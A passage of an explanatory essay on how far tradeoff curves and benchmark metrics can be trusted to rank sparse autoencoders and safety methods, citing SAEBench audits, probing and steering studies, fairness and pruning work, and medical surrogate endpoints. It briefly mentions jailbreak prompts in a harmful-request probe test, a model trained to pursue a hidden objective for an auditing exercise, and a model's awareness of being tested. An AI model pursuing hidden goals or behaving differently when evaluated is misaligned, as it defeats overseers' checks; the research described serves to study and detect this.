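These results may not hold for other language models. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, they found the same trends in fidelity, but Matryoshka SAEs no longer scored highest on SCR. They suspect such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

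### Can the benchmark's own metrics be trusted?

Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, audited most of these metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) and recommended that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

In the audit, Chanin first measured how much scores vary by chance. He ran each test five times on one public SAE, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise from the test. The table includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

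| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
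| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before we can be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Since s is itself an estimate from five runs, the right multiplier comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and is 2.78. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

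2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

If we knew s exactly, the threshold would be 2.77s. By the same reasoning, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5s. (The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from its formula.) With 10 latents removed, the average TPP score was 0.025 and the threshold was about 0.04, so one SAE could score twice as high as another without the difference being reliable.

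The formula covers only noise in the test. Scores also vary because retraining the same design with a different seed gives a different SAE. To measure this variation, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka variants three times each. With 10 latents removed, each training seed produced a different winner on both SCR and TPP. Only seven of the 34 scores in this experiment clearly distinguished the variants: four basic statistics (including reconstruction error), two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

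Chanin also tracked the scores of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs during training. With 50 or more latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell for all four as training went on. With 10 removed, SCR scores still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens of training text. Chanin considers this a clear sign of a bad metric, because it ranks a less trained SAE as better.

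That argument holds only if training improves SAEs in every respect, which is doubtful. Training can favour absorption, which makes concepts harder to isolate, so even a sound measure of isolation might fall as training continues. It might also fall for BatchTopK SAEs but not for Matryoshka SAEs, as SCR did with 10 latents removed.

Comparing SAEs against known features avoids this assumption. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, then checked whether the SAEs whose directions best matched those features also scored best on each metric.

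| Metric | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with the match to true features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |

SCR's correlation was reasonable when few latents were removed and strongly negative when many were. Even with 10 latents removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three other artificial datasets, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each test had only five trained SAEs. TPP scores were more closely related to features that the SAEs were too small to contain than to features they should have learned, so it is unclear what TPP measures.

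Reconstruction error was the steadiest metric. Its differences between the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were about 14 times as large as its fluctuations during training, compared with five to seven times for sae-probes. It also ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order for all three training seeds. The variant that sampled the fewest shorter lists of latents at each training step came first, but on sae-probes with five latents, another variant came first for all three seeds. Reconstruction error is therefore highly reliable, but that doesn't tell us which variant has the most useful latents.

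### What survives of the SAEBench ranking

If we exclude SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The audit didn't cover absorption, since Chanin regards it as a test for one specific fault rather than a measure of general quality. But the evidence for the absorption lead is strong, because Bussmann and colleagues found a roughly tenfold difference between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which is probably too large to be noise. RAVEL's disentanglement score has little noise, but nobody can compare it with known features, because it requires a real language model. The lead on sparse probing is the weakest of the three, because Karvonen and colleagues found that all the designs scored within a narrow range.

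The SCR result may still be informative. SAEBench's main results come from removing 20 latents, and Chanin found a positive correlation with the true features at that setting. On the audited SAE, the average SCR score with 20 latents removed was 0.263, and the smallest reliable difference was about 0.03. A lead of 30–40% would be several times larger than that difference, so noise in the test alone is unlikely to explain it.

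Noise also weakens the broader case against the curve, because a noisy downstream metric will disagree with the curve even when the curve is right. Chanin found that the metrics broadly agreed with one another when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 among the four similar Matryoshka variants. The absorption results are therefore much better evidence against the curve than small disagreements on other metrics.

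Even the dependable metrics can miss serious faults. Chanin shuffled the dictionary of a working SAE, so that each latent was active on the same texts but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents are active, but RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE might therefore pass all the tests relevant to detecting concepts and still be useless for editing a model.

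### Probing and steering with different designs

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled the 113 datasets that sae-probes uses. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also used SAEs from SAEBench to compare eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

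Release date only roughly tracks position on the curve, since Matryoshka was the newest design but did not have the best curve. But developers had justified most of the newer designs by their improved curves. If those improvements carried over to probing, we would expect probing results to improve more clearly with release date.

SAEs can also be used to steer a model towards a concept, by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models and tested them with AxBench, a steering benchmark. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table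 lists the designs from best to worst SAEBench curve at low L0, with each design's steering score averaged over the three models.

| Design | Steering score, all latents | Steering score, selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.163 | 0.444 |
| TopK | 0.169 | 0.309 |
| JumpReLU | 0.133 | 0.315 |
| Gated | 0.124 | 0.280 |
| ReLU | 0.155 | 0.346 |

Before selection, the four newer designs rank almost the same in steering as on the curve. ReLU has the worst curve but steered better than JumpReLU and Gated on all three models. After selection, BatchTopK is clearly ahead and ReLU comes second. This comparison is rough because most of these SAEs had an L0 of 160 or more, where the newer designs have similar curves.

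The choice of latents affected scores more than the choice of SAE design. To select latents, Wang and colleagues amplified one at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its next word changed. Using the latents that caused the largest changes raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.34, while the best and worst designs had differed by only 0.045. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best.

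They mainly asked whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.30, where 1 means the rankings agree on every pair and 0 means they agree on half, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. After selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study shows that replacing the curve with an interpretability score wouldn't solve the problem, though it didn't test whether SAEs with better curves steer better.

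Interpretability scores can also mislead. In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an imaginary SAE in which most latents respond to specific pairs of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction. This SAE's average interpretability score would be very high. The researchers therefore recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with an extra penalty on latents that are active very often. Fidelity at a given L0 became slightly worse, so someone choosing by the curve alone would have rejected the penalty, but the weighted interpretability scores stayed the same or improved.

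### SAEs against simpler tools

Most of Kantamneni and colleagues' study compares SAEs with methods that don't use them. To build an SAE probe, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, then fit a logistic regression to those latents. The other methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly. The researchers simulated a user who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results.

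With plenty of balanced data, the user would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a few meaningful latents might be harder to overfit. They tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, strongly unbalanced classes, up to half of the labels randomly flipped, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions.

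A latent can look right on one set of prompts and fail on another. One latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all.

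Weak baselines can make SAEs look better than they are. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes performed better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave those probes a good way to combine information from the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

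Smith and colleagues ran a test closer to a real safety task, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks attached, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. To keep the probes from just spotting alarming words, they also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

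A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. The best single SAE latent did much worse. Probes using about 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. The researchers had expected the opposite from good SAEs. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the gap came from poor fidelity. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. So the SAE had discarded information that helps detect harm in unfamiliar data. Better fidelity might have helped, although the problem was hard to see from the familiar data alone. Smith and colleagues suggest the sparse probes may also have failed because harmful intent is not a simple combination of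 a few concepts, or because the SAE represents misleading cues as clearly as useful ones.

SAEs also did badly in the original AxBench tests by Wu and colleagues in 2025. According to Chanin's summary, steering with SAEs was worse than both prompting the model and steering along the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept.

None of these comparisons shows that the sparsity-against-fidelity curve ranks SAEs wrongly. A probe has no L0 or reconstruction, so it can't be plotted on that curve. Researchers could therefore keep improving the curve without learning from it that a simpler tool works better.

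### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well SAEs score when the training of one part is blocked or restricted. In one version, the directions in the dictionary stay fixed at random values. In another, the part of the SAE that decides which latents are active stays random, except for its thresholds. A third, "soft-frozen" version lets each direction change but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

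The paper reports that these SAEs match fully trained ones. Its headline figures are 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts with RAVEL. However, the probing and editing figures come from different partly random SAEs, and none does well on every measure. All the figures are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, using the better of two random starting points for the fixed directions.

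| | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activity | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three sets of activations from two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gaps on these metrics are uncomfortably small, though the results don't show that training achieves nothing.

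The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds, because it can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point.

Chanin's shuffled dictionary helps explain the interpretability result. Automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, which the soft-frozen SAE could still learn. When Korznikov and colleagues randomised the activity of latents instead, only about 30% of them scored above 0.7.

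Fidelity distinguished trained SAEs from partly random ones better than the downstream metrics did. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. This is a point in favour of the curve, since a large loss of fidelity indicated that an SAE had learned less.

But SAEs with equal fidelity can differ greatly in what they have learned. In an artificial test with 3,200 known features, Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs at the correct L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, so we shouldn't conclude that it is the best design.

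### Where SAEs have helped

Training a probe requires labelled examples of the thing one wants to detect, but training an SAE doesn't, so an SAE may be more useful when people don't know what they are looking for. Probing and steering tests can't measure this advantage because they start from a known concept.

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in the data for their harmful-intent test. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that all the questions in their data were harmless, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They corrected this before training the linear probe that outperformed the SAEs. Without the correction, the probe might have learned the same shortcut.

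Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used a latent for ungrammatical text to find errors in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, the latent matched the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. But the researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also reveal the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, they used a latent for punctuation to discover that AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop and human ones often in a space, and they reached the same conclusion by running a probe over general text. SAEs may therefore be a convenient way to find faults in data more than a unique one, partly because public collections already come with descriptions of many latents.

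Auditing a model for unknown problems is a more promising use. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, and SAEs were among the techniques they used. Smith and colleagues still consider SAEs promising for exploratory debugging and cite this work as an example. The exercise supports using SAEs, but it didn't compare SAEs with different curves, so it isn't evidence that the curve helps in choosing one.

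Developers also use interpretability when they test their own models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested as an influential example. The study began with Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. It shows that interpretability methods can contribute to a safety assessment, but it provides little evidence about which SAE to use.

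Wang and colleagues' gains from selecting latents suggest that some of the poor steering results reflect how people used SAEs as well as how good the SAEs were. A preliminary post in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. The June issue (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and introduces a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. Anthropic is also developing alternatives, including natural language autoencoders, in which researchers train Claude to translate internal activations into readable text.

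Google DeepMind's team became less optimistic about SAEs after its harmful-intent test and moved much of its effort elsewhere. In their report on the test, Smith and colleagues wrote that future work should focus much less on improving the sparsity-against-fidelity curve and more on fixing known faults, and they named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. In December 2025, several of the same researchers released Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of SAEs. According to Chanin, it includes Matryoshka SAEs whose shorter lists vary randomly in length during training. Four other designs had better curves in SAEBench at low L0, so the curve alone would not have led the researchers to choose Matryoshka SAEs.

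## How can a curve be checked before it is used to choose a method?

A gap between two curves helps in choosing a method only if it appears again when someone repeats the experiment and corresponds to a gap in task performance. It makes sense to repeat the experiment first, because that takes only more proxy scores, which are easy to collect, and a gap that disappears can't predict task performance.

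### The best of many runs

A tradeoff curve joins the best scores at each level, so its height depends partly on how many runs the researchers had to choose from. Suppose two methods are equally good, and scores from repeated runs of each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 5 runs is 1.16 points above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 points above it. A team that runs its own method 50 times and a rival's 5 times will therefore see its own method lead by about 1.1 points on average, even though the two are equally good.

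If the runs differ in their settings, such as the learning rate, the winning settings may really be better, and other people can use them too. The lead then comes from unequal effort, and giving the other method 50 runs would remove it. If the runs differ only by chance, the best one was lucky and a repeat will probably score lower. Equal numbers of runs cancel the luck only if both methods are equally variable. With 50 runs each, the best score from a method with a standard deviation of 2 points would be about 2.2 points higher than the best score from an equally good method with a standard deviation of 1.

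Choosing a method and reporting its score on the same data adds another bias. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of 1.3 points. If a researcher picks the highest scorer among 50 such classifiers, its score will be about 2.8 points too high on average, or less if the classifiers tend to fail on the same examples. Scoring the chosen classifier again on fresh examples removes this bias. But a test set is no longer fresh once a whole field has used it to choose methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) compares the long effort to raise scores on a popular benchmark to repeatedly reusing one validation set.

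### A ranking that changed under equal conditions

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, retested a claim from hundreds of papers that newer methods achieve better tradeoffs between accuracy and fairness than postprocessing, the standard baseline from 2016. These methods try to give groups, such as races, equal error rates when a classifier makes decisions about people. Postprocessing takes an ordinary model that gives each person a risk score and sets a separate threshold for each group, while the newer methods change the training data or the training algorithm. The tradeoff curve plots accuracy against the largest gap between any two groups in their true positive or false positive rates.

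Two differences had made these comparisons unfair. People usually ran postprocessing so that the gap was exactly zero, while the rival methods left some gap and kept more accuracy. The methods also started from different underlying models, so one could look better at achieving fairness only because its model was better. Suppose a postprocessed model has 78% accuracy with no gap and a rival has 80% with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. But if the postprocessed model could reach 81% when its thresholds allowed a gap of 0.05, the rival would be less accurate at the same level of fairness.

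Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version of postprocessing that allows any chosen gap. To separate the fairness methods from the underlying models, they introduced "unprocessing", which resets a finished model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring the gap. Unprocessing restores the accuracy of a model that looked inaccurate only because of its fairness constraint, but it doesn't fix poor risk scores.

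On each of five sets of US census data, they trained 20 algorithms with 50 random settings each. Four were ordinary algorithms, and 16 were combinations of those with five fairness methods. On validation data, they picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and postprocessed it to a range of gaps in steps of 0.01. They scored everything on separate test data. On every dataset, this one model with different thresholds matched or beat all 1,000 trained models, within 95% confidence intervals. They got the same result with two racial groups instead of four, and on a smaller medical survey. In total, they trained 11,000 models.

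Still, on three of the five census datasets, the model with the best underlying scores came from training with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since some of these methods take 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. It can't be the whole explanation, because the method that produced the best model on two of those three datasets takes less than 10 times as long.

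Their conclusion may not hold for images or text, which they didn't test. In theory, postprocessing is close to optimal when the risk scores are close to the best possible, which is plausible for large tables of census data, though theorists have constructed cases where it is not optimal. Some datasets also can't be used to distinguish fairness methods. With two racial groups, the most accurate models on two of the census datasets had a gap below 0.01 without any attempt to reduce it.

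A similar mistake is easy to make with safety methods. If one defence has an adjustable threshold and another has only one published result, the fair comparison is to adjust the first defence's threshold until both refuse equally often, then count the attacks that succeed against each.

### Too few points and too few runs

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which removes weights from a neural network to make it smaller or faster. Tradeoff curves for pruning plot accuracy against the reduction in size or the gain in speed. Pruning clearly works, and many methods do better than random pruning when they remove a large share of the weights. But Blalock and colleagues couldn't work out which method was best.

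The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method. Most gave three points or fewer for each curve, and often only one. Of the results that Blalock and colleagues collected for four of the most common combinations, only one included any measure of spread, although methods often changed accuracy by much less than 1%. Even for the same network, AlexNet, an early image classifier, the papers' counts of the operations needed to process one image ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion.

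Blalock and colleagues then pruned over 800 networks under controlled conditions. When they compressed one network to a sixteenth of its size, changing only the random seed moved accuracy from 0.61 to 0.88. Accuracy collapses near that level of compression, so a single run there could have made the method look very good or very bad.

The ranking also depended on whether the curve plotted accuracy against size or theoretical speed. On ImageNet, removing the smallest weights across the whole network gave higher accuracy at a given size, while removing the smallest weights in each layer gave higher accuracy at a given theoretical speed. The better choice therefore depends on whether memory or computing power is scarcer.

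The starting network mattered too. Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of one network with different learning rates and pruned both. Layer-by-layer and whole-network pruning did about equally well on copy 1, but whole-network pruning was better on copy 2 at high compression. Researchers often try to correct for different starting networks by reporting the change in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself, but that correction failed here. Judged by the change in accuracy, layer-by-layer pruning of copy 2 seemed to beat whole-network pruning of copy 1, even though it never beat whole-network pruning of the same copy.

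"What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?" recommends at least five points per curve, at compression ratios such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with means and standard deviations, on at least three combinations of dataset and network. More points make a method less likely to lead at every point by luck. If two methods are equally good and the noise at each point is independent, one will lead at all of three points 25% of the time, but at all of five points only about 6%. Points that share a starting network or a test set are not independent, so leading at all of them is weaker evidence that a method is better.

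### Curves that cross

Curves often cross. In the pruning experiments, a method that scores weights by both their gradients and their size was the most accurate on one network at compression ratios below 10, but fell behind at higher ratios. To pick a single winner, researchers sometimes summarise each curve with one number, such as its average height or the area under it. The result can then depend on where the curve starts and stops. The scores below are invented.

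| Cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Method D | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

C has the higher average, 0.74 against 0.71. If we leave out the lowest cost, D has the higher average, 0.79 against 0.77. Someone who plans to run the method at a cost of 4 should choose D in either case.

Hypervolume is a common summary in optimisation with several goals. With two axes, it is the area covered by the combinations of cost and score that a method's points equal or beat, up to a reference point that the analyst picks. If the reference point is a cost of 5 and a score of 0, C has a hypervolume of 2.86 and D has 2.66. If the analyst moves it to a cost of 10, C has 6.96 and D has 7.16, so the ranking reverses although no measurement has changed.

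These summaries are reasonable when nobody knows yet where on its curve the method will run. They also never rank a dominated curve above the one that dominates it, because the dominating curve has at least as large a hypervolume for any reference point. But a larger hypervolume doesn't imply dominance, so a reader who sees only the number can't tell whether the curves cross. Cruz and Hardt judged two fairness-training methods best by area, but they also plotted the curves, which show that each method is better than the other in places.

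### Correlation within a method and between methods

If a gap passes these checks, the next step is to test whether it predicts task performance. The correlations often used to defend a proxy may come from varying one method's setting, and such correlations are little help in choosing between methods. In the invented example from the first section, the correlation between proxy and task scores is exactly 1 within each method but about 0.05 across all six points. Method A has a higher proxy score than method B at every cost level, but a lower task score.

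A high pooled correlation wouldn't have shown that the proxy was safe to use either, because the correlation depends on how widely the researchers varied the settings. Suppose they had tested seven costs instead of three, with proxy scores from 0.3 to 0.9 for A and from 0.2 to 0.8 for B, on the same two straight lines. The pooled correlation would be 0.71, and A would still trail B by 0.12 at every cost. A paper could then report a strong correlation across 14 models for a proxy that leads readers to choose the wrong method.

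A curve can be checked by comparing how methods differ on the proxy with how they differ on the task. Methods A and B provide only one such comparison, no matter how many settings the researchers test.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) makes the same argument about medical trials. It plots the outcome against a measurement, with one straight line for treated patients and another for untreated ones, so the measurement predicts the outcome perfectly within each group. If the line for treated patients is steeper, treatment can lower the average measurement and still raise the average outcome.

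This can happen when a measurement counts harmless and dangerous cases alike. In an invented example, a drug cuts the share of people with bowel polyps from 40% to 30% but raises the share of those polyps that are dangerous from 10% to 20%. If half of the dangerous polyps turn into cancer, the cancer rate rises from 2% to 3%. The paper describes a real trial of the drug finasteride, in which fewer treated men developed prostate cancer but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade. Counting successful attacks on a language model could mislead in the same way if a defence stops many trivial attacks but lets through a few more of the serious ones.

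### Surrogate endpoints

The heart drugs mentioned in the first section show how much a direct test of the outcome can add. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), drug-company records on more than 3,000 earlier patients had shown no sign of this danger. The trial revealed it with about half as many patients by randomly assigning them to a drug or placebo and counting deaths.

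In 1989, the year in which the trial stopped both drugs, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A valid test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To make this usable, he required that the outcome not depend on the treatment once the surrogate is known. In simplified notation,

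P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome.

For safety methods, T is the task result, S the proxy score and Z the method. Under the criterion, two methods with the same proxy score should do equally well on the task. In the invented example, B does better on the task at equal proxy scores, so the criterion isn't met. One can test real methods the same way by finding a setting of each that gives the same proxy score and comparing the task results. If one curve lies wholly above the other, the two settings will have different costs, and someone has to judge whether that could explain the difference in task results.

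Prentice stressed that a surrogate's validity depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol later turned out to have the same limitation. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease, but a combined hormone therapy lowered cholesterol and increased heart disease, presumably by another route such as blood clotting. Likewise, a proxy that has ranked one family of safety methods correctly may fail for a method that works differently.

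The criterion is hard to verify, because failing to find a leftover effect of treatment doesn't prove that there is none. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting checklist, calls it conceptually important but of limited practical use. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed measuring the relation across many trials instead. Let αᵢ be the effect of treatment on the surrogate in trial i, and βᵢ its effect on the true outcome. The simpler version of their trial-level measure is

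R²_trial = squared correlation between αᵢ and βᵢ across trials.

Buyse and colleagues also calculate an individual-level R², the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients after removing the effects of trial and treatment. In advanced ovarian cancer, they tested time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. The individual-level R² was 0.89 and the trial-level R² was about 0.94, and they concluded that this surrogate was usable. In an eye disease, they tested vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at a year. The individual-level R² was 0.48 and the trial-level R² was 0.69, which they judged too low.

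A surrogate can predict outcomes well at the patient level but poorly at the treatment level. Breast cancer patients whose tumours disappear after drug treatment live longer. Yet *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* cites an analysis of randomised trials in which the treatments' effects on this response accounted for only 9% of their effects on long-term outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually pass at the patient level but less often at the treatment level. One reason it gives is that treatments can affect the outcome without going through the surrogate.

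### What carries over to safety methods

The distinction between levels carries over completely, but the statistics mostly don't, because there are too few independent methods. If five methods gave a correlation of 0.8 between differences on the proxy and differences on the task, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.99. Even with 20 methods, it would run from 0.55 to 0.92. Many methods are also closely related. For example, most of the sparse autoencoder designs in SAEBench differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents are active, so seven designs provide less information than seven unrelated methods would.

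Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they split the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 units to compare. Safety researchers can similarly repeat one comparison on several language models and datasets. But all the ovarian centres compared the same two drug combinations, so the high correlation they found is evidence mainly about that pair. Buyse and colleagues describe applying such a result to a new treatment as a leap of faith. Repeating a comparison of methods A and B on ten models likewise gives little evidence about method C.

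AI researchers also have an advantage over doctors, who need years to measure survival and can't give the same patient both treatments. A safety researcher can apply two methods to copies of the same model and often test both on the task within days. Direct testing then takes less work than validating the proxy, and it doesn't require assuming that old methods resemble the new one. Validation is more attractive when the task is rare, or is slow or dangerous to test, but those cases also have the least data to validate against.

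The test used in place of the task may itself be a weak proxy. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Alignment benchmarks often targeted qualities with disputed definitions, such as harmlessness. These percentages are rough because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

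Replacing a proxy with a "downstream" benchmark helps only if the benchmark is closer to the job the safety method is meant to do. One safeguard is to check whether two tests of the same job rank the methods alike. The reasoning, given in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is that if several benchmarks measure one ability, their scores should share a signal beyond the quirks and errors of each. Bean and colleagues also recommend reading the failures. If a model fails a test of harmful-request detection because it formats its answers wrongly, the score partly measures formatting.

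### A short procedure

These checks can be combined into five steps. The costs vary widely, but most of the money goes to testing the task and repeating runs.

1. Name the decision. Write down which methods are candidates, what job they are for, what cost is acceptable and how large a difference would change the choice. This takes a meeting and no computing, and it often shows that most of the curve doesn't matter. If an application can accept at most 0.1% more refusals, for instance, nobody needs to know which method wins at 5%.

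2. Test a few points of each curve on the task. Three settings per method are a reasonable start, spread over the acceptable range, with the same underlying model and comparable tuning. If possible, include a pair of settings with equal proxy scores, as a test of Prentice's criterion. For two methods this means six evaluations before any repeats. Each may take minutes if it runs on labelled data, but human attackers spent thousands of hours testing one version of Anthropic's classifiers.

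3. Include a simple baseline, and tune it as carefully as the other methods. Postprocessing was such a baseline for fairness, and a linear probe is one for sparse autoencoders. Simple baselines often cost little to run. Once a model's risk scores are available, for example, calculating the postprocessing thresholds usually takes a few seconds.

4. Report the spread, using repeated runs and data that played no part in choosing the settings. The cost rises steeply as the gap shrinks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the standard deviation between runs, one needs about 17 runs of each method, and for a gap half as large about 64. With only a few runs, it is better to calculate the smallest reliable difference, as Chanin did for SAEBench, and to treat anything smaller as a tie.

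5. State the range in which the ranking holds, including the costs, models and kinds of input tested, and where the curves cross. This costs nothing beyond the earlier steps, but it may mean giving up a claim that one method is better in general.

In the invented example, step 2 would reveal the error. Testing just one setting of each method at a cost of 2 would show B ahead on the task by 0.12. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.02, three runs of each would make chance an unlikely explanation. The conclusion would then be that B is better at costs from 1 to 3 on the models tested, and it would not extend to a cost of 10.

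Some choices don't need all five steps. If the axes show what people care about, such as the actual running cost and the refusal rate on real traffic, you only need to check whether the gap is real. A curve is also enough for adjusting the setting of a single method, if someone has shown that the proxy tracks the task for that method over the same range. It may be enough for comparing close variants trained on the same data, if earlier variants ranked the same way on the proxy and the task. And when a wrong choice is easy to notice and reverse, it can be sensible to pick the method with the better curve and test it in use.
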